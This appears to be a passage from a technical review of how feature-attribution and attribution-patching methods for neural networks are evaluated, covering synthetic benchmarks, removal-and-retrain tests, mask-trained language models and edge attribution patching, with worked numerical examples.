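On ordinary grids, where one network processes all four photographs together, the gradient methods did poorly. Positive pixel-level scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied IG to the same late layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. For one of the networks, pixel-level IG did better than Grad-CAM after its map was blurred with a very wide filter, 257 pixels across on a 448-pixel grid. That fits the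 earlier finding that IG scores are more reliable when summed over regions. But the right answer on ordinary grids is uncertain, because features of one dog may actually raise the score for another.

### Networks trained to follow a rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled what the network learns instead of how it is connected. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random positions. The labels follow one of seven rules, which are either simple (the label depends on only one object, such as the large box) or complex (it depends on several). Under one complex rule, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter otherwise.

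After training the network, the researchers checked that it labelled new images correctly for every combination of objects. They then measured what share of the attribution fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as a success.

With simple rules, IG, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT usually succeeded on average, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed for every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects under both simple rules. With complex rules, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT only narrowly passed the 50 percent mark on average, and only one version of LRP succeeded for every combination, under one rule. The IG maps highlighted essentially every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

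The black background probably raises the scores of some of these methods. With a black baseline, all of IG's attribution has to fall on the objects. The plain gradient can also put attribution on the background, which lowers its score. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, the worst-case scores of all the methods were far below 50 percent even for simple rules.

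Correct labels show which objects decide the label, but an irrelevant letter could still change the logit slightly without changing the label. A method that gave such a letter a small score might be right about the logit. Such small effects can't explain the larger failures, in which irrelevant objects got more attribution than relevant ones.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) had suggested that gradients highlight relevant features better in adversarially robust networks, which are trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. Tests with SMERF partly confirmed this: the gradient and SmoothGrad did better on robust networks under simple rules, but all methods still did worse under complex rules.

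### A system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, took their known answers from physics. They trained a small network to predict the state of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. The system consists of three equations derived from a model of fluid convection, and its state moves chaotically around two lobes, sometimes crossing from one to the other. The network's predictions explained 99.99 percent of the variance in test data.

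Because they knew the equations, they could compute the true derivative of the future state with respect to the current one. They put this derivative into the formula for each family of methods.

| Methods | Reference answer |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | The true derivative at the current state |
| Gradient times input, LRP | The true derivative times the current state |
| IG, Shapley values | The true derivative averaged along the path from the baseline, times the change |

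At 500 test points, the two attribution families matched the signs of their own reference 90 to 100 percent of the time, and those of each other's reference 65 to 76 percent of the time. The difference was clearer in the sizes of the attributions, whose correlation with the matching reference was 0.86 to 0.99, except for one version of LRP, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference from another family. A benchmark that used only one of these references as the truth would have marked most of the other methods as failures because they measure something different.

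The attributions agreed least with the references in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. They were closer to the physics near the crossing between the lobes, where the forecasts were less accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors hardly grow in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there with many different wrong slopes.

The disagreement in the lobes therefore comes more from the network than from the attribution methods. If the network's gradient differs from the slope of the true system, the network has learned the wrong slope, and an attribution that matched the physics better would be less faithful to the network. Comparing attributions with the physics is a useful way to test a forecasting network, but it can't test an attribution method separately from the network it explains.

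### Same prediction, different attribution

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can manipulate an attribution map by changing the input very slightly, while the prediction stays almost the same. This is possible because a small change in the input can change the output's gradient much more than the output itself.

For the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂², the output at (1, 0) is 1 and the gradients are 1 and 0, so only x₁ seems to matter. At (1, 0.02), the output is 1.02, but the gradients are 1 and 2, so x₂ now ranks first. In general, if we move a distance ε in a direction where the slope starts at zero and the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is h, the slope in that direction changes by about hε and the output by only about ½hε². Here h is 100 and ε is 0.02, which gives changes of 2 and 0.02. An image can be changed in thousands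 of directions, so an attacker has a good chance of finding one with high curvature.

IG is stable in this example. With a zero baseline, its scores go from 1 and 0 to 1 and 0.02. But averaging along a path doesn't always make attributions stable. As we saw earlier, IG's scores for max(x₁, x₂) jump near a tie.

The gradient of a ReLU network can jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a rounded version of ReLU whose curvature is never more than β/4, so a smaller β makes the gradient change more gradually. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an image classifier with softplus and found that IG scores predicted the effect of perturbations much better. However, the replacement changes the function, so the scores describe the smoothed network and may be wrong for the original.

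A change in the attribution can be correct, since the gradient of x₁ + 50x₂² does differ between the two points. Higgs and colleagues make the same argument about weather and climate models, where a small change near a tipping point can have a large effect, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. But treating one map as a description of all similar inputs is a mistake. An auditor can recompute the attribution at nearby inputs with almost the same output and check whether the ranking stays the same. This check matters most when the person who supplies the input has a reason to hide what the model relies on.

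Attributions can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2019 test in which the experimenter adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer so that everything after it stays the same. Suppose the model is 2x and the input is 3. After a shift of 1, the model becomes 2(x − 1) and the input becomes 4. The output is 6 and the gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 8. The IG score with a zero baseline also rises from 6 to 8, because an input of 0 now corresponds to −1 in the original data. If the baseline moves from 0 to 1 along with the data, the IG score stays at 6.

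## Removing parts of the input to check an attribution

Nobody knows the right attribution for an ordinary trained network, but we can remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If those features matter, the output should change more than it does when we remove features at random. Removing a pixel or a word usually means replacing it with something else, such as grey or a mask token.

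### How the tests work

In the table, Aᵢ is the score of feature i and x∖S is the input with the features in the set S removed.

| Test | Calculation | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x∖{i}), for one feature at a time | Gives each feature a score of its own |
| Deletion curve | Remove features from the top of the ranking down and average the outputs along the way | Low |
| Insertion curve | Start with everything removed, restore features from the top down and average the outputs | High |
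| Comprehensiveness | f(x) minus the output without the top k features | High |
| Sufficiency | f(x) minus the output with only the top k features | Low, despite the name |
| Sensitivity-n | Correlation, over many sets S of n features, between the sum of Aᵢ in S and f(x) − f(x∖S) | Near 1 |
| Infidelity | Average squared difference between the same two quantities | Near 0 |

Researchers mostly use comprehensiveness and sufficiency on text, taking f as the probability of the predicted label and averaging over several values of k. Infidelity also works with other changes to the input, such as added noise. Each of the first five tests needs either just a ranking or no attribution at all, while sensitivity-n and infidelity depend on the sizes of the scores.

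### Five tokens, several verdicts

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the tokens "A superb wonderful short film". In this invented example, the output score rises by 6 if the text contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, by 2 if it contains "short", and by 1 if it contains "film". "A" has no effect. An empty text scores 0, so the full text scores 9.

Ranking P is superb, short, film, wonderful, A. Ranking Q is superb, wonderful, short, film, A.

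| | Ranking P | Ranking Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs during deletion | 9, 7, 6, 0, 0 | 9, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Deletion average (low is good) | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Outputs during insertion | 6, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 6, 6, 8, 9, 9 |
| Insertion average (high is good) | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Comprehensiveness, top 2 (high is good) | 2 | 6 |
| Sufficiency, top 2 (low is good) | 1 | 3 |

No pair of tokens scores higher on sufficiency than the top two in ranking P. The same pair scores hardly better than chance on comprehensiveness, since removing a random pair lowers the output by 1.8 on average. The scores differ because one word of praise and a different kind of token are the best pair for keeping the output high, but we have to remove both words of praise to bring it down.

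The tests that use the sizes of the scores can conflict too. Occlusion gives the tokens scores of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, in text order. A method that divides the total of 9 among the tokens might give 0, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

| | Occlusion scores | Shares of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity-1 (correlation) | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Sensitivity-2 (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Infidelity over all ten pairs | 3.6 | 5.4 |

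When pairs of words are removed, the shares have the better correlation, but the occlusion scores have the lower (better) infidelity. Occlusion predicts nine of the ten pairs exactly but is off by 6 for the joint effect of "superb" and "wonderful". The shares predict that pair correctly but overstate the effect by 3 for each of the six pairs that contain only one of the two words.

### Dependence or confusion

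All these tests run the model on inputs with parts removed, which are out of distribution for most models because their training data included few such inputs. The output may therefore fall because the model relied on the removed part, or only because the removal made the input unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information needed to label the photographs was still in them.

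Comparing a ranking with random removal does not fully solve the problem, because the two can damage the picture in different ways. Scattered grey pixels create false edges all over a picture, while a single grey block leaves the rest intact. A ranking may beat random removal partly because the pattern of pixels it removes is more disruptive.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar damage.

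1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the modified training images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the modified test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

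The experiments used ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs. When the model was retrained after pixels were removed, removing those that the gradient, guided backpropagation or IG ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. This held for every dataset and every percentage of pixels removed. An edge detector, which ignores the model, did at least as well as these methods. All three methods had seemed to work when the model was not retrained.

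Squaring the scores before ranking brought the three methods slightly above random. Squaring changes the order only by moving strongly negative scores up, so the methods had failed partly because they ranked those pixels last. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The first averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image, and the second takes the variance of the scores over those copies. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an equally poor result for IG on the small images of CIFAR-10, where accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed.

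### What retraining changes

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, which, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, may use features that the original ignored. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining ones may hold the same information.

Their artificial example shows how far the two models can differ. It has 16 features, given by

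x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues use generated data in which each example has sixteen features, but only four carry the signal that determines the label. All sixteen contain shared noise, and each also has its own separate noise. They treat a ranking that puts the twelve features without signal first as the worst possible one. When features are removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy falls quickly. If the model is retrained, accuracy holds until 75 percent of the features are gone and the signal features start to be removed.

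They count this in favour of retraining. But a least-squares model generally gives the twelve features weight because, as suppressor variables, they let it cancel the shared noise in the other four. The sensor that recorded only interference in an earlier example was also a suppressor variable. The original model does depend on the twelve features, so the drop without retraining is at least partly real. ROAR shows that another model doesn't need them, which is a fact about the data.

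The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the label, because the attribution map used to choose them depends on what the first network detected in the image. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, which counts against the method even though it located the bird precisely. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) lists this leak among its reasons for avoiding retraining. The leak may help explain why IG did worse than random, since a ranking with no information should have tied with random.

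In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. They found a bias in favour of removing pixels in compact patches.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained accuracy, scattered random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
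| Retrained accuracy, one random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The random rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard, although it contains no information about the network. A network can estimate an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the pixels in the middle of a large hole.

Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. It still improved results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such side effects. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed regions may explain some of their success.

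A small example from the same paper shows that the problem isn't specific to images. The input is two random bits, and the label equals the first. Half of the models rely on the first bit and the rest on the second, and the attribution correctly identifies the bit each model uses. Removing that bit destroys the label information only half the time. If the attribution instead always selects the first bit, removal destroys the label information every time. The ROAR result improves, even though the attribution no longer depends on the model.

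### Agreement and validity

ROAR trains a different model on inputs with parts removed, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the August 2026 paper on the language model Steerling-8B, proposes training the model being explained on such inputs from the start. It defines an attribution as faithful, for a chosen set of interventions, if two conditions hold.

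- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ. If Δ is the measured change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs changed in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

How well attribution scores agree with the effects of interventions depends on which interventions we allow. In the five-token example, the occlusion scores exactly match the effects of removing single tokens, so ξ can be 0. If we also allow removing pairs of tokens, ξ has to be at least 6.

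Agreement between attribution scores and the effects of removal is also too easy to achieve on its own. Occlusion scores match the effects of single removals by construction, even if the model handles every damaged input badly. Validity only partly rules out that case, because a model can be trained on masked inputs and still handle them badly. How well the model handles masked inputs therefore needs to be tested separately.

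### Training with a mask token

Madsen and colleagues built and tested such a model, starting from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Pretraining masks only about 15 percent of the tokens, while removal tests mask up to 100 percent, and a model may lose its ability to handle the mask token when it is trained on a new task.

Masking therefore continues during training for the new task. In each batch, half the texts stay whole. For each of the others, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and hides that share of the tokens at random. The model learns to predict the label from the remaining tokens.

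To check that training with masks had made masked inputs familiar to the models, the researchers hid every token. A model then can't do much better than guess the most common label. Models trained with masks matched the accuracy of that guess, while models with ordinary training did worse. A statistical test of the models' internal values also found that masked texts consistently resembled familiar ones only after training with masks, except on a few datasets at 100 percent masking. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

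A mask-trained classifier learns to estimate the label from the remaining words, including what they suggest about the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of absence "conditional". It follows the correlations in the data, like the score that gave body mass index some credit earlier. If a mask-trained model has learned that "wonderful" often accompanies "superb", masking one of the two words may hardly change its output. That is how this model behaves, but a model trained without masking might respond differently.

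### Measured results

Madsen and colleagues scored attribution methods by masking the highest-ranked tokens, recomputing the attribution on the rest, and repeating until no tokens were left. The table gives the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, in percent. A negative number means the ranking did worse than random. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 is an artificial question-answering task.

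| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| IG, absolute values | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, absolute values | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Signed IG clearly beats random masking on both tasks. It matches the method that masks each token in turn on bAbI-2, but does much worse than that method on SST2. The masking methods have an advantage because the test also works by masking, and the search in the last row optimises the test result directly. Signed scores also have an advantage, because masking tokens in order of signed score can remove the evidence for one label first and leave the evidence for the other, which leads the model to give wrong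 answers rather than just guess.

Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on models without mask training, because masked inputs would have been out of distribution for those models. Their results therefore don't show whether mask training makes attributions more faithful.

Steerling-8B extends mask training to text generation, with a separate masking rate for each block of 64 tokens. During instruction tuning, its developers masked the user's prompt as well as the answer, so that prompts with missing words would remain similar to the training data.

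The paper defines input attribution as the change in a logit when the mask replaces a token, but the scores it displays come from IG with the mask as baseline. The two can differ, as they did for the product of two features. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern a separate part of the model that represents named concepts, and none compares the IG scores with the effect of masking. We therefore don't know whether the two agree for the paper's input attributions.

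### What the masks cost

Madsen and colleagues found no loss of performance for RoBERTa on unmasked text across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of the model sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks.

The loss in performance is harder to isolate for Steerling-8B. It averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged 48.2 to 67.3 percent. One of those six, LLaDA 8B, was also trained to fill in masked tokens. It averaged 61.8 percent, slightly more than the 60.0 percent of the conventional LLaMA3 8B, so mask training doesn't rule out competitive performance.

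Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe interpretability as reducing performance by a small, fixed amount. That amount is for the concept part, which they added to models with and without mask training, and does not include the masks' own effect on performance.

Too much masking did lower Steerling-8B's performance. During its first training run, the developers gradually raised the typical masking rate to 80 percent, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They then continued training from the end of that run in two ways. The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 41.6 percent when masking rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, but fell to 28.0 percent when they were centred on 80 percent.

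### Models that never saw a mask

Most language models have no token that means "absent". Madsen and colleagues suggest training the model further with random masks added to the input, or telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some content is redacted. They leave both to future work. Further training would also change the model, which is one of the problems with ROAR.

Some tests of attribution methods keep each input word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), these tests may keep more words for a method with higher average scores, making it look better for that reason alone. The paper proposes comparing methods at the same expected share of retained words.

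Without a trained mask, it is sensible to try several replacements that fail in different ways. Suppose we want to know whether a model relies on "Colosseum" when it completes "The Colosseum is in", and we score the output as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

| Replacement | Edited prompt | Unwanted change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "The is in" | Breaks the grammar and shortens the text |
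| Neutral text | "The building is in" | Adds whatever the model associates with "building" |
| Matched counterfactual | "The Louvre is in" | Adds evidence for Paris |

If the score falls only after deletion, broken grammar is a likely cause. If it also falls when "building" or other neutral words such as "place" replace "Colosseum", the model probably relies on the name. Replacing it with "Louvre" should lower the score more, because that removes evidence for Rome and adds evidence for Paris, so the size of this drop doesn't measure what "Colosseum" contributed alone.

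Making the same kinds of edits to words that the attribution ranks low also helps. If deleting "is" lowers the score as much as deleting "Colosseum" does, the deletion test doesn't show that "Colosseum" matters more. If an edit makes the rest of the prompt much less probable under the model, that is a rough sign that the model may be reacting to an odd sentence.

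## Attribution patching: estimating interventions on internal components

Activation patching needs one run of the model to test each component. That is practical for a few hundred attention heads, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per token position. At one run per second, patching them all would take about 86 years for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses gradients to estimate the results of all these runs at once.

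### From an experiment to a gradient

Researchers usually pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted prompt that differs in a way that changes the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses clean prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is a common test case because researchers have mapped a circuit for it by hand in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

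Let a be a component's value in the clean run and a′ its value in the corrupted run, with δ = a′ − a. Let f(a) be the output score on the clean prompt as a function of this one component. Activation patching measures Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a). A Taylor expansion gives

f(a + δ) = f(a) + ∇f(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything after the linear term, so its estimate is

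Δ̂ = ∇f(a)·δ

Attribution patching needs three passes, however many components the model has. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient. The formula is one-step IG with the corrupted value as the baseline, but with the opposite sign, because patching measures the change from the clean value to the corrupted one.

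*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the estimate from components to the connections between them, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to each component in a transformer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so we can corrupt what component u sends to component v without changing what u sends elsewhere. The estimated effect is (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)·∇ᵥf, where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and ∇ᵥf is the gradient with respect to the input of v. All the connections into v share this gradient, so three passes are still enough to estimate the effects of all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small.

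As with any matched baseline, a component with the same value on both prompts scores zero, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that different corrupted prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. Their method ranks parts of the network without using corrupted prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases, finds the directions that these gradients share, and ranks each part by its share in those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings did about as well as EAP and its variants. However, a gradient with respect to the weights measures how the output would respond to slightly different weights, not what made the output differ between two prompts. The evaluation also replaced activations with corrupted ones, so its results still depend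 on the choice of corrupted prompt.

### A patch across a curve

Suppose the output is the sigmoid of a, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patching changes a from 4 to −4.

| Calculation | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- |
| Run the function at −4 (true effect) | −0.964 |
| Use the slope at 4 (attribution patching) | −0.141 |
| Use the slope and the curvature at 4 | −0.686 |
| Average the slopes at five points along the way | −0.968 |

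The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018. The curve is almost flat at 4, and multiplying its slope there, 0.0177, by the change of −8 gives about a seventh of the true effect. The second derivative at 4 is −0.01703, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.01703) × 64 = −0.545. Adding it brings the estimate to −0.686, which is much closer to the true effect of −0.964 but still too small in magnitude.

For the last row, we divide the interval from 4 to −4 into five equal steps and take the slope at the midpoint of each. The slopes are 0.038, 0.140, 0.250, 0.140 and 0.038. Their average is 0.121, and multiplying by −8 gives −0.968. With more steps, the result approaches −0.964, for the same reason that IG scores add up to the change in output.

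Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. If patching changes a from 0 to 4, the slope at 0 is 0.25 and the estimate is 1, about twice the true effect of 0.482.

Averaging took five gradients here, but running the function once at −4 gives the exact answer, so averaging gradients wastes effort for a single component. It saves time only if the same few runs supply gradients for many components at once, which requires changing all those components together.

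### How close the estimates come

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the results of real patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The scores accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the real effects tended to be about half as large as the estimates. When they gradually moved each outlying connection they examined from its clean to its corrupted value, the output score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the sigmoid example with a patch from 0 to 4.

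EAP nevertheless recovered known circuits well. On two of three tasks, its ranking matched the circuits researchers had found by hand more closely than ACDC, an earlier method that removes connections one by one using real patching. The scores can identify a circuit even if most of them are the wrong size, as long as they separate the important connections from the rest. In the IOI task, only six connections outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

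Agreement with a hand-made circuit is a fairly weak standard, though. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. Hanna and colleagues later found that an EAP circuit can share most of its components with the hand-made one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour when everything outside the EAP circuit is corrupted.

### Why attribution patching misses components

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a first filter, then actually patch the top-ranked components. This second step catches components that the estimate ranked too high, but not those it ranked too low to be patched. They found two main causes of these missed components and corrected both in a variant called AtP\*.

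The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of its score. The worked example therefore also describes a head that puts 98 percent of its attention on one token in the clean run and 2 percent after the patch. Attribution patching would underestimate that key's importance by a factor of seven.

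AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights, so the linear approximation covers only the part of the network after the softmax. In the example, where the output is the attention weight itself, this gives exactly −0.964. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

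The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect through a later layer is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

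To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a twelve-layer model, the estimate is 10 when the layer that carries the indirect effect is blocked, 0 when the component's own layer is blocked, and 0.1 when any of the other ten is blocked. The twelve estimates sum to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer drops out of the top of the ranking.

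Kramár and colleagues tested these corrections on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Recomputing the attention weights removed many of the misses among queries and keys. Blocking layers clearly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was more than five times the total effect, as the explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation also tends to be specific to one pair of prompts, so blocking layers helps less when researchers average over many pairs, and Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case.

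They measured how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the runs for checking. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* usually needed even fewer. They did not examine whether the estimated effects had the right size, so these results are compatible with the low R² that Syed and colleagues found. They expect the estimates to be less reliable for whole layers, because curvature can cause more error when the change is larger. There are few layers, so real patching is usually feasible.

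### Moving the whole input

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. Let x and x′ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG runs the model on m blends of the two and replaces EAP's single gradient with an average:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ᵥf(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each run gives gradients for every connection, and m = 5 was enough in the experiments. An EAP-IG score doesn't converge to the effect of patching one connection alone, because all the components change together as the input changes. The activations inside the network also don't change linearly when the embeddings do, and the scores need not add up exactly to the change in output.

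Blended inputs also solve a problem that arises when researchers use the KL divergence as the output score. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. It is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. The gradient is generally not zero on blended inputs.

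Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on clean prompts with every connection outside the circuit set to its corrupted value, and rescaled the output score so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the corrupted run. On IOI, the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6, while the circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG did better than EAP on four of the other tasks. The difference was largest on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and on naming the category of a word. In the verb task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. One reason was that EAP left many heads without input, while the other methods gave a high score to the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP (a layer of neurons that follows an attention layer).

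EAP-IG ranked connections better than EAP mainly among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit. Across all the connections, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from real patching. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, but their total error was not consistently lower. In the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence even found a better-performing circuit than real patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have left out heads that lower the model's performance. Another possible reason is that real patching tests each connection separately, and connections that matter individually don't always make the best set.

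*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradient is close to zero along parts of the straight path that EAP-IG follows. For one connection in the IOI task, this happened in the first and last fifth of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output for the corrupted input. The table compares circuits that contain 2.5 percent of the connections in GPT-2 small, or about 800.

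| | IOI: behaviour recovered | IOI: time | Greater-Than: behaviour recovered | Greater-Than: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. All three methods do well on this task, and EAP-GP's extra computing time improves the results only slightly. The gain on IOI is large. The theory behind EAP-GP is less convincing than these results. The paper describes the path as ending at the corrupted values, but every step has the same length and nothing in the update rule makes the last step end there. Using more than five steps also sometimes made the circuits worse, whereas an estimate of an ordinary integral should become more accurate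 with more steps. EAP-GP is therefore best treated as a search procedure that works well on these tasks.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) implement this in *RelP* by treating parts of the calculation as constants during the backward pass. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The gradient includes the effect of Φ(x) changing with x, but RelP holds Φ(x) fixed, so the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. Normalization layers divide by a measure of spread, which RelP also holds fixed.

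The next table gives the correlation with real patching over 100 IOI prompts, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
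| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the measured effects, while RelP's correlated almost perfectly. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching did slightly better than RelP. RelP's correlations were much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so its GPT-2 results may not carry over to bigger models. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

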